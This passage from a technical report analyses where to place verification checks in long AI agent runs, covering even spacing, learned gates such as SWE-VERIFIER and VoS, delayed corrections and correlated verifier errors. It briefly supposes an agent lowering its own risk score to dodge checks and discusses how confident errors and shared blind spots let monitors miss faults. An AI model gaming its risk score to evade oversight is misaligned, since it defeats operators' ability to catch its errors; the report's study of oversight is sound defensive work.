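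The program needs a success probability for each step and estimates of how long each confirmation, inspection and redone step takes. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose success probabilities are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, where each of these actions takes one unit of time. If step 1 is already verified, the best schedule places confirmations after steps 2, 3 and 5. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can reschedule confirmations for the remaining steps. The operator can also update the success probabilities as results come in.

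Their trial with 48 people covered three kinds of task. The researchers simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same whether participants confirmed its work on the program's schedule or only once at the end.

| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

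The overall saving was the 13.54% reported earlier. Each intermediate confirmation took 38% less time than one at the end, because the user had fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Some said that a bad result at the end left them unsure where to start looking for the error.

The time saved depended heavily on where the mistake occurred. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. They increased the time by 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier confirmations had found nothing and the final one would have caught the problem soon enough. If agents' decisive errors tend to come early, as they did on Terminal-Bench, real runs may benefit more than this average suggests.

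However, every run in the main comparison contained one planted mistake. At the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and intermediate checks would only slow them down. Others would have several mistakes, and checks should save more time in those. The study is therefore a fair test of how people handle one error, but not of the average time saved in real use. Its agent was also much less reliable than current agents on tasks this short, and a better agent would need fewer confirmations.

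Participants didn't always want checks where the program put them. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few interruptions, although the agent's error rate was highest on that task. They also wanted closer supervision of important tasks, such as planning a trip. The program doesn't account for importance because it counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest including other factors, such as money and risk, and making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions.

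### Why even spacing is a good default

When the error rate is the same at every step, even spacing minimizes the expected work for any given number of segments. The expected work on a segment rises faster and faster as the segment gets longer, so lengthening one of two equal segments adds more work than shortening the other by the same amount removes. In the running example, ten segments that alternate between 10 and 30 steps would take an expected 307 steps of work, compared with 293 for ten segments of 20.

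Even spacing is also the cautious choice when nobody knows where the error will fall. In the worst case, the error comes at the start of the longest segment between checkpoints and spoils all of it. Nine evenly spaced intermediate checks divide a 200-step run into ten segments of 20 steps, so the error can spoil at most 20 steps. Any other placement of the nine checks leaves at least one segment longer than that.

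Emadi reaches the same schedule by asking a different question, which is how to learn from the results of many runs which step of a process tends to cause failures. Every later step weakens the evidence about an earlier one, because good and bad intermediate work can lead to similar outcomes. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the evidence, at most ηᵈ is left after d steps, and the number of runs required grows in proportion to 1/ηᵈ.

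With η at 0.9, judging a step from a check 20 steps later takes about eight times as many runs as judging it directly. Judging it from a result 200 steps later would take more than a billion times as many. The hardest step to judge is the one furthest from its next check, so the schedule with the best worst case makes the longest gap as short as possible. In Emadi's simulations of 20-step processes with three checks, worst-case error was 40% to 47% lower with even spacing than with front-loaded, back-loaded or random schedules.

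Even spacing stops being optimal when some steps blur the signal more than others. Emadi instead proposes limiting the total signal lost between checks. Starting from the first step, the operator places each check as late as the limit allows. This *greedy* method uses the fewest checks that keep every segment within the limit, and puts them closest together where the signal fades fastest.

That schedule can differ from the one that minimizes rework. A stretch of routine editing might make the evidence about earlier decisions harder to read while introducing few errors. An operator who wants to use the logs to improve the agent would put more checks there, while one who only wants to finish the current task would put them around the risky decisions. Emadi also points out that some work can't be judged halfway. A component may be testable only after assembly, and an odd-looking step in a proof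 may turn out to be valid once the rest is written. Neither schedule helps if the verifier can't judge the work at the chosen point.

### Errors that become harder to see

So far, this report has assumed that a check 20 steps after an error is as good as one right after it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this assumption on a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer edited the result without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output and looked for them after each stage.

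| Checked after | GPT-4o without the source | Program with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The detection rate fell most at the first handoff. A verifier can easily compare a wrong cost figure with the filing, but once the analyst has turned it into a growth rate, the verifier has to reverse the calculation to find the mistake. The reviewer had little effect on the detection rate because it changed the wording more than the figures.

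In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three plans on a similar chain built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the final report, 60.7% of the planted errors survived with no checks, 58.4% with a check only at the end, and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it couldn't have lowered the survival rate. The small difference from having no checks must come from variation between runs. The checks at handoffs, by contrast, passed corrections to the next agent. A fair comparison would have let the final check send the report back for revision. The fall in detection rates is better evidence for checking early, since those rates were measured with the same instruments at different points.

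The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, they would have caught 89%. The later checks mostly found errors that the first had already found, so repeating the same check added little. But all the errors entered before the first check, an advantage it wouldn't have if the analyst or writer also made mistakes.

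Catching an error did not always repair the report. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a wrong figure, the next agent left out the correction, so the report was missing the number. An automatic quality rating fell from 4.44 out of 5 with the end check to 3.93 with checks at every handoff. Rolling back to the researcher and extracting the figure again might have avoided the missing numbers, but it would have required another attempt.

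Some errors become harder to detect as the agent builds on them. This is a reason to space checks more closely than √(c/e), and to check just before the work changes form, such as when figures become prose or a design becomes code. An operator can measure the effect by planting errors in past runs and seeing how the detection rate falls as the agent continues.

More frequent checks may bring little benefit if the verifier is weak. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared checks every five steps with a single check of the outcome, using the same ordinary multimodal model as the verifier. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the agent's success rate was 21.7% without checks, 23.4% with an outcome check and 24.3% with periodic checks. On the web tasks of VisualWebArena, the figures were 45.0%, 46.1% and 46.9%. In these tests, a better way of prompting the verifier produced larger gains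 under both schedules, and it helped more than changing when the verifier ran.

### Corrections that arrive late

When a verifier finds a problem, some systems send a correction to the agents, which have kept working in the meantime, instead of rolling back. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows mathematically how such late corrections can make matters worse. In the paper's model, several agents hold numerical beliefs about a claim. In each round, they move towards one another's beliefs, while a verifier pushes them towards the truth by an amount that depends on how wrong they were some rounds ago.

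The simplest case has one belief and no influence from other agents. Let x be its error, δ the delay in rounds and β the strength of the correction:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − βxₜ₋δ

Without a delay, a correction of strength 0.7 removes 70% of the error in each round. With a delay of two rounds, the verifier keeps correcting in the same direction after the belief has reached the truth. An error that starts at 1 swings to −1.31 after four rounds and to 1.56 after nine, and keeps growing. The error dies out only if the correction strength β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the delay in rounds. That limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five.

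The equations are exact, but it isn't clear that language models behave like them. In an exploratory analysis of an experiment where an outside program calculated delayed corrections to numerical estimates, Itkin found larger swings with longer delays in five of the six models tested. In a separate study with 400 factual questions, the models declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether delay made their errors more or less variable. An agent can also read the evidence behind a correction, while in the equations a belief moves by a fixed proportion.

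An agent can introduce an error by following a correction for a problem it has already fixed. In the billing example, a verifier might report that prices are a hundred times too high after the agent has already corrected the unit. Following the report would then make them a hundred times too low. A correction should therefore identify the version of the work it refers to, and the agent should check whether the problem is still there before changing anything. Rolling back to the version the verifier examined avoids this problem because it discards all later work.

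## Choosing which steps to check while the agent runs

An evenly spaced schedule uses only what the operator knows before the run starts. During the run, each step gives the operator new information about where a check would be useful. For example, the agent may propose deleting a directory or hesitate between two explanations for a failed test. But the operator doesn't know what the remaining steps will involve, and a check used at step 40 is no longer available for a riskier action at step 160.

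Let x be the expected harm that checking the current step would avert. x equals the probability that the step is wrong, times the verifier's detection rate, times the loss if nobody notices the error. Suppose the verifier detects 90% of errors and every step has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a bad edit wastes 20 steps of work, checking an edit averts 0.01 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.18 wasted steps. If a bad deployment does as much damage as 5,000 wasted steps, checking a deployment averts the equivalent of 45 wasted steps. An operator who looked only at the probability of error would value the two checks equally.

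### The value of keeping a check

Suppose r steps remain, including the current one, and the operator has b checks left. Let V(r, b) be the most harm that the operator can expect to avert from here on. Using a check now averts x and leaves b − 1 checks for the other r − 1 steps, while skipping this step keeps all b. Taking the better option each time gives the Bellman equation

V(r, b) = E[max{x + V(r − 1, b − 1), V(r − 1, b)}]

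where E is the average over the possible values of x. The operator should therefore check the current step when

x > V(r − 1, b) − V(r − 1, b − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the check, which is the extra harm the operator could avert later with b checks instead of b − 1.

In the simplest case, the operator has one check, and x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 at each step, regardless of earlier steps. The mathematician Leo Moser posed this problem in 1956, with random numbers in place of risky steps. It is easiest to solve by starting from the last step, where the operator has no reason to save the check and averts 0.5 on average by using it. With two steps left, the operator should therefore check the current one only if x is above 0.5. This happens half the time and averts 0.75 on average. Otherwise the operator waits and averts 0.5 on average, so the check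 is worth 0.625 overall. In general, if keeping the check is worth v, having it one step earlier is worth (1 + v²)/2. This gives 0.695 with three steps left and 0.742 with four.

A check on a randomly chosen step would avert 0.5 on average. An operator who knew all four values of x in advance would pick the largest and avert 0.8 on average. The rule achieves about four fifths of that improvement over a random check. For a 200-step run, the bounds in Gnedin's *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) put the value of the check at about 0.99. On long runs, the operator uses the check a third of the way through on average.

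If risks are evenly distributed, checking the best steps is at most twice as effective as checking random ones. Real risks are probably much less even. In a 200-step run with 190 ordinary edits and ten actions as risky as the deployment above, ten random checks would prevent about 24 steps of waste, while ten checks on the risky actions would prevent 450. A list of dangerous commands may be enough to find those actions.

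### Several checks

*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) solves a more general problem, in which a manager assigns workers to jobs that arrive one at a time. Each job has a random value x, each worker has a known probability p of success, and the expected reward is px. With n jobs left, the best policy divides the range of x into n intervals. A job whose value falls in the highest interval goes to the best remaining worker, a job in the next interval to the second best, and so on.

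For monitoring, each check is a worker with p = 1, and each step that goes unchecked gets a worker with p = 0. When x is uniform between 0 and 1, the operator should use a check if x is above these thresholds:

| Steps left | One check left | Two checks left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two checks in four steps avert 1.32 on average, compared with 1 for two random checks.

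The boundaries between the intervals depend on the number of jobs and the distribution of x, but not on the workers' success probabilities, so the same boundaries work for verifiers of different quality. Let x now be the harm that a perfect check would avert, and suppose the operator has two verifiers, one that detects 90% of errors and one that detects 50%, and can use each once. With four steps left, the better verifier should check the current step if x is above 0.695, and the weaker one should check it if x is between 0.5 and 0.695.

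*Phase transition in a sequential assignment problem on graphs* (2015) cites a result by Albright and Derman that, on long runs, the threshold settles at a fixed percentile of x. An operator who can check 5% of the steps should therefore start by checking only those whose risk is above the 95th percentile.

If the operator has many runs and can move checks between them, a fixed threshold is also better than a separate budget for each run. In Moser's four-step case, checking every step with x above 0.75 uses one check per run on average and averts 0.875 per run, compared with 0.8 for exactly one check in each run, even with perfect foresight. About a third of runs get no check, and others get several. An operator can pool tokens this way, but can't pool interruptions if a customer will tolerate only two per task.

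### When the assumptions fail

The thresholds require the distribution of x, which the operator can estimate from past runs. Without it, the operator may only be able to tell whether a step looks riskier than the earlier ones. Choosing a step from such comparisons is the *secretary problem*, which Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019) review in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*. The best way to catch the single riskiest step is to let about 37% of the steps pass and then check the first one that looks riskier than all before it. This finds the riskiest step 37% of the time. It works poorly for agents because half the faults in the larger of Wang and colleagues' collections had occurred by 18% of the way through the run.

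The operator also rarely knows how many steps remain. Goldenshluger and colleagues extend Moser's problem to sequences of random length. If a check is worthless once the run ends, the threshold should be lower than for a run of known length. For example, if each step has a 25% chance of being the last, runs average four steps. The threshold then stays at 0.45 throughout, and the check averts 0.60 on average, compared with 0.74 when the run is known to have four steps.

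The rule's most serious problem is that it treats each step's x as unaffected by other checks. This is reasonable for an irreversible action, which the verifier must examine before it happens, but wrong for ordinary work with absorbing errors, where a check at step 50 can also reveal an error made at step 45. In that case, a check averts more harm the longer it has been since the last one, so if all steps are equally risky, the checks should again be evenly spaced. The operator can include the time since the last check in the Bellman equation, which makes the calculation larger but no harder in principle.

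The operator also needs an estimate of x that the agent has not distorted. In Taori's *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026), a firm can verify only some of the applicants for a set of jobs, and applicants may exaggerate their qualifications. The best policy has a threshold of the same form as the one above, but while the firm has more jobs left to fill than checks left to use, deciding at random whether to verify works as well as the threshold. If an agent could lower its own risk score, the operator would need random audits too.

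### A gate for coding agents

A *gate* is a program or model that decides at each step whether to use a check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one for coding agents. Before the agent acts, a small model reads the proposed action and the history and scores the action from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one.

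To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had strong and weak models suggest different actions at each point. They carried out each suggestion and gave the results to GPT-5.6, which scored the suggestions. The small model then learned from about 30,000 scored actions to predict the scores without access to the results.

The researchers tested the gate with two agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Costs are relative to those of the same agent without checks.

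| Plan | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Gate, about 3.5% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Every step, small model as verifier | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Every step, agent's own model as verifier | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Three complete runs, own model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

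The gate matched or beat the more expensive plans, but it improved only slightly on running without checks. For MiniMax-M2.7, it raised the success rate by 1.7 percentage points, while the success rate without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between repetitions. Zou and colleagues also chose this agent's threshold using 202 of the test tasks. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is stronger evidence, because they applied one threshold without tuning it for that agent and had not trained the gate on its actions.

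With another version of the gate, which triggered on only 0.45% of steps, or about once every five runs, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 76.9% of the tasks. If the gain is real, roughly one in fourteen of these checks turned a failure into a success.

The 3.5% figure counts only the steps where the agent had to propose alternatives. The small model scored every step, which Zou and colleagues assumed cost nothing. That may be close to true for a four-billion-parameter model beside a much larger agent, but an operator who pays for each call would need to include the cost of scoring.

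More checks sometimes made the agent worse. On the 202 tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.5% without checks, 72.3% when the gate triggered on 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when the same small model compared alternatives at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model learned from clearly different actions, while an agent's own alternatives tend to be nearly identical, so it may replace a good action with a slightly worse one.

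Telling the agent about the verifier also hurt its performance. When MiniMax-M2.7 knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to make them diverse, its success rate fell to about 70%. It also switched from exploring the code to fixing it at different points than usual. Operators may therefore do better not to mention the verifier in the agent's instructions.

### Gates for reasoning and workflows

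*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* filters candidate steps in mathematical reasoning before verifying them. At each step, the model proposes several next moves. Simple rules reject moves that are malformed or contradict known facts, and a learned score ranks the rest. The system sets how many of the top moves to send to the verifier, using the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. On the MATH problems, it reached 55.2% accuracy with an average of 44.8 verifier calls. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, reached 51.8% with 64 calls.

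The explanation for this saving is less clear than the result. The paper argues that the verifier should examine more moves when their scores are close together, but under its formula the verifier examines fewer, unless one of the weights is negative. The model that proposed the moves was also very small, with one billion parameters.

*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) divides a budget set by the user among searching for solutions, sampling more answers and verifying them. A controller chooses among these based on the current uncertainty and how much reliability each is likely to add. In tests with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, question answering and short programming tasks, it reached the same levels of reliability as fixed plans, including one that verified everything, at lower cost. These tasks are much shorter than a long agent run, so the results don't show whether the controller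 can save checks for a risk that appears a hundred steps later.

Some systems decide where to check before the run starts. *Sherlock*, from Microsoft, finds the error-prone stages of a workflow through counterfactual analysis (examining how the outcome would change if something had gone differently) and places verifiers only at those stages. Later stages start while the verifier is still working, and the system rolls back if the check fails. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no verification, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right stages.

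### Does uncertainty mark the right steps?

Many gates trigger when the agent seems unsure. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether those are the steps where intervention helps in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks: writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They went back to every step except the last, gave the agent some help, and let it continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 new endings to compare with the originals.

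The help took one of four forms:

- The agent reflected on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic checked the work and suggested a correction if it found a problem.
- A stronger model chose the next action.
- An adviser gave guidance based on a list of the agent's common mistakes.

The researchers also calculated 14 measures of uncertainty at each step, mostly from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words.

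On AppWorld, uncertainty was moderately good at identifying failing runs. Given one failed run and one successful one, a classifier using all 14 measures could tell which was which up to 73% of the time. But uncertainty was a poor guide to which step needed help. The steps within a failed run can be ranked by uncertainty and by how much the adviser's guidance improved the result. Even for the best of the 14 measures, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

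That best measure was the probability the model gave when asked whether its own step was right. It was among the weakest at identifying Gemma's failed runs, and for Qwen it tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. Choosing the measure that best predicts failure would therefore probably give an operator a poor one for placing checks. Still, for both agents and all four kinds of help, the step that the model's probability ranked first was the best place to help more often than a random step was.

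Finding the first mistake didn't show where help would be most useful either. In the failed AppWorld runs that help could rescue, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third of the run, but help was most useful in the middle. Help also improved results less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. This may be because an agent can follow a misguided plan through many reasonable-looking steps before making a clear mistake.

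Help at the wrong time was also risky. All four kinds of help lowered the average score when given at a random step of a successful AppWorld run. The most harmful kind caused 14% of Gemma's successful runs and 32% of Qwen's to fail. Even the critic, which sent nothing if it found no problem, did some harm. Part of the loss may come from rerunning the agent, since a rerun can end differently even without help. A check that only reads the work and rarely raises a false alarm should be safer than these interventions.

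### Learning where help works

Li and colleagues used their new endings to train a gate called VoS, short for "value of steering". It uses all 14 measures and the step number to estimate how much the adviser's guidance at that step would change the final score. It intervenes at most once per run, at the first step where the estimate reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the gate would disturb no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%.

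The table compares VoS with no help and with a plan that helps every run once, at a step chosen from the training data.

| Benchmark and agent | No help | Help in every run | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 76.6% | 82.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

On AppWorld, VoS raised Gemma's success rate from 69.0% to 73.6% but Qwen's only from 65.5% to 66.6%. Helping every run lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues also built a version that reviews a finished run and can roll back to any step. Across both versions, VoS beat five existing triggers based on uncertainty in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in 10 after the researchers subtracted the effect of simply rerunning the agent.

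The gate's training target made a large difference in the version that reviews finished runs. For Gemma on AppWorld, a gate trained to predict failure raised the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, while one trained on the measured effect of help raised it by 4.4 points. During live runs, the gains were 3.5 and 4.6 points, respectively. Allowing up to five interventions added only modestly to the benefit. For every method that helped, the first intervention gave at least 70% of the best gain.

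VoS estimates a quantity close to the x in the Bellman rule, and this quantity can be negative when help would do more harm than good. In Moser's rule, x is never below zero, so the operator always uses the last check. If x can be negative, the same formula leaves the check unused when no step is worth checking. VoS keeps its threshold constant during the run, which suits a budget shared across many runs.

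Training such a gate takes a lot of computing. Li and colleagues reran the agent from every step with every kind of help, and the results apply only to that agent, benchmark and kind of help. An operator could rerun a random sample of steps instead, but the estimates would be noisier. The 14 measures also require the model's word probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't supply.

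### Confident errors

If those probabilities aren't available, the operator can ask the agent how confident it is. Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps, so a gate that used only this answer couldn't choose among them. On AppWorld, such a gate gained at most about a third as much as VoS.

Suppose the error rate is 1% on the confident steps and 4% on the rest. A gate that checks all the less confident steps examines 14% of the run and covers 39% of the errors, almost three times as many as the same number of random checks would cover. But the other 61% of errors occur on the confident steps, which the gate never checks.

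Confident errors may also last longer. If the agent in the billing example is confident about the price unit, it will also be confident about the edits and tests that follow, so a gate based on its confidence could go the whole run without triggering a check.

An operator can reduce this risk by reserving some checks for steps chosen at random, regardless of the gate's score. These checks also measure the error rate on steps that the gate would skip. Without them, the operator finds errors only in steps the gate selects, and a gate retrained on those results would keep missing the same kinds of errors. Information that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as which files an action changes, can also help.

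### Gates compared with fixed schedules

A fair test would give a gate and a simple schedule the same number of checks. Few studies do this, but two include a comparison in which the gate used fewer checks than the schedule.

| Source | Plan | Checks used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Every fifth step | 21% of steps | 75.0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Steps that fix the code | 9% of steps | 76.2% |
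| Zou and colleagues | Closing steps of the task | 4% of steps | 76.6% |
| *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation* | Fixed number at each point | 54.0 calls | 51.8% |
| *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation* | Number depends on uncertainty | 44.8 calls | 55.2% |

The coding results come from a preliminary experiment with MiniMax-M2.7, which solved 75.5% of the tasks without checks. Each plan ran only once on the 500 tasks, so the 1.6-percentage-point difference between checking every fifth step and checking the closing steps could be due to chance. The costs also leave out the model that sorted steps into phases. If the advantage is real, an operator could get much of it with a simple rule to check the work before the agent submits it.

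The difference is larger in the mathematical results, but the plan that adapted to uncertainty also ranked the moves with an extra score learned from the verifier's past outputs. Some of its advantage may come from better ranking rather than uneven allocation. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a verifier ran while a model was reasoning. Adapting the interval improved accuracy by up to 3.1% over beam search with less than half the computation.

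In all these experiments, the verifier chose between possible continuations, but a checkpoint also limits how much work an error can spoil. A gate that triggers no checks for 100 steps loses that protection. The operator can keep some of it by combining a sparse schedule with a gate. In the running example, checking every 20 steps uses 12 checks on average, and checking every 40 steps uses 7.5. An operator limited to 12 checks could choose the wider spacing and leave the other 4.5 to a gate. Including the work the gate's checks take, the expected total rises from 293 steps to about 347. The change is worthwhile if each of the gate's checks averts at least 12 steps' worth of harm. That is far more than a check on an ordinary edit averts, but about a quarter of what a check on the deployment averts.

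## What imperfect verifiers do to the plan

The checkpoint formula assumes a perfect verifier, which operators rarely have. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues also analyse verifiers that make mistakes. Their agent proposes a step, submits it to t checks, and keeps it only if they all accept it. Otherwise, the agent tries again from the same point.

Let e be the per-step error rate, p_r the chance that a check rejects a right step (its false alarm rate), and p_a the chance that it accepts a wrong one (its miss rate). If the checks err independently, an attempt is right and passes all of them with probability a = (1 − e)(1 − p_r)ᵗ. It is wrong and passes with probability b = e(p_a)ᵗ. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

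q = b/(a + b)

and the agent needs 1/(a + b) attempts per accepted step on average. With e = 5%, p_a = 20% and p_r = 10%, a 50-step run goes as follows:

| Checks per step | Surviving error rate | Chance the run succeeds | Steps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8% | 50 |
| 1 | 1.16% | 56% | 58 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 88% | 65 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 97% | 72 |

Each pass multiplies the odds that the step is wrong by the likelihood ratio of a pass, p_a/(1 − p_r), as in the sequential tests. Here the ratio is 2/9. If the verifier accepts wrong steps as often as right ones, the ratio is 1 and repeating the check doesn't help.

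False alarms matter more on longer runs. A longer run needs a lower surviving error rate, which takes more checks per step, and each extra check rejects more sound work. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed therefore grows faster than the length of the run. With the verifier above, a run ten times as long needs roughly 12 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. With a 40% false alarm rate, it would need about 29 times as many.

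In the 200-step running example, misses do much more damage than false alarms. With this verifier checking every 20 steps, the expected work rises only from 293 steps to 311, but just 62% of runs finish without an error. Checking more often hardly improves the success rate, because the verifier still misses a fifth of the errors. Checking every step would raise the rate only to 64% and increase the expected work to 1,120 steps. These figures assume that each check covers only the work since the last one, so an error missed once stays in the run.

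### Shared blind spots

The formula is too optimistic when checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the verifier still misses 20% of errors, but always the same kind, such as a misread price unit, and catches all the rest. A second check finds nothing that the first one missed, but it rejects some correct steps. It therefore raises the surviving error rate from 1.16% to 1.28% and lowers the chance that the 50-step run succeeds from 56% to 52%.

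Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to such cases by replacing (p_a)ᵗ with the average of Vᵗ, where V is the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong step. The average of V² is 4% if every wrong step has a 20% chance of passing, but 20% if a fifth of wrong steps always pass and the rest never do.

When the researchers used GPT-6 Astra as a verifier, its mistakes did depend on the step. It accepted naturally occurring wrong answers at a different rate from answers they had deliberately corrupted. An operator who estimates the miss rate from planted errors could therefore get it wrong. A tendency to miss the same errors would also explain why the later handoff checks in Singh and Pawar's financial reports added so little to the first.

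### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different model for each check does not make the checks independent, because different models often fail on the same cases. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

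In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ carries as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

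That study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a separate test, where it chose the better of two responses.

Correlations are higher still among some newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of responses to compare. Each chose the better response more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three therefore provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across six frontier models, judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were.

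Weaker models made more independent errors. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open model was 0.07. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own, so using only the most accurate judges worked better than adding more independent ones.

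A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Another check or a better verifier

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much a second verifier adds. If two verifiers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same error with probability

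p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two verifiers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors that the first missed. With p = 20%, that share is 80% if the verifiers are independent and 35% if ρ = 0.56.

The table applies this to the 50-step run with two checks per step, assuming false alarms remain independent. The last column gives the detection rate that a single verifier with a 10% false alarm rate would need to leave the same surviving error.

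| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Chance the run succeeds | Equivalent single verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.26 | 8% | 77% | 91% |
| 0.36 | 10% | 73% | 89% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 66% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.56, raising one verifier's detection rate from 80% to 86% does as much good as adding a second check. The better verifier also rejects sound work less often than the two checks do. Suppose an ordinary check takes as much work as one step, and the second check runs only if the first accepts. An attempt and its checks then take 2.87 steps of work on average. The single verifier needs 10% fewer attempts, so it breaks even at 3.18 steps per attempt, including its own check. It is the better choice if its check takes less than about 2.2 times the work of an ordinary one. That limit is the same in every row, but when the verifiers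 are independent, the single one has to detect 96% of errors to justify that much work.

The measured correlations come from judgments of short claims and responses, so an operator would have to measure them again for agent steps. The operator would run both verifiers on a sample of steps with known errors, then count how many errors each verifier misses and how many both miss.

In Gorbett and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy also helped more than variety. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers called probes that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Replacing the models' written answers with probes lowered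 the share from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were more accurate. In Kohli's main tests, the best single judge matched the panel of nine on one dataset and beat it on the other two, by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking verifiers about a claim and its opposite separately, as Gorbett and colleagues did. In the billing example, an operator could ask whether the code treats an invoice total of 1,250 as more than $100, and then whether it treats it as $100 or less. A verifier that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. This test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses an error when a verifier accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

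### When a verifier gets worse unnoticed

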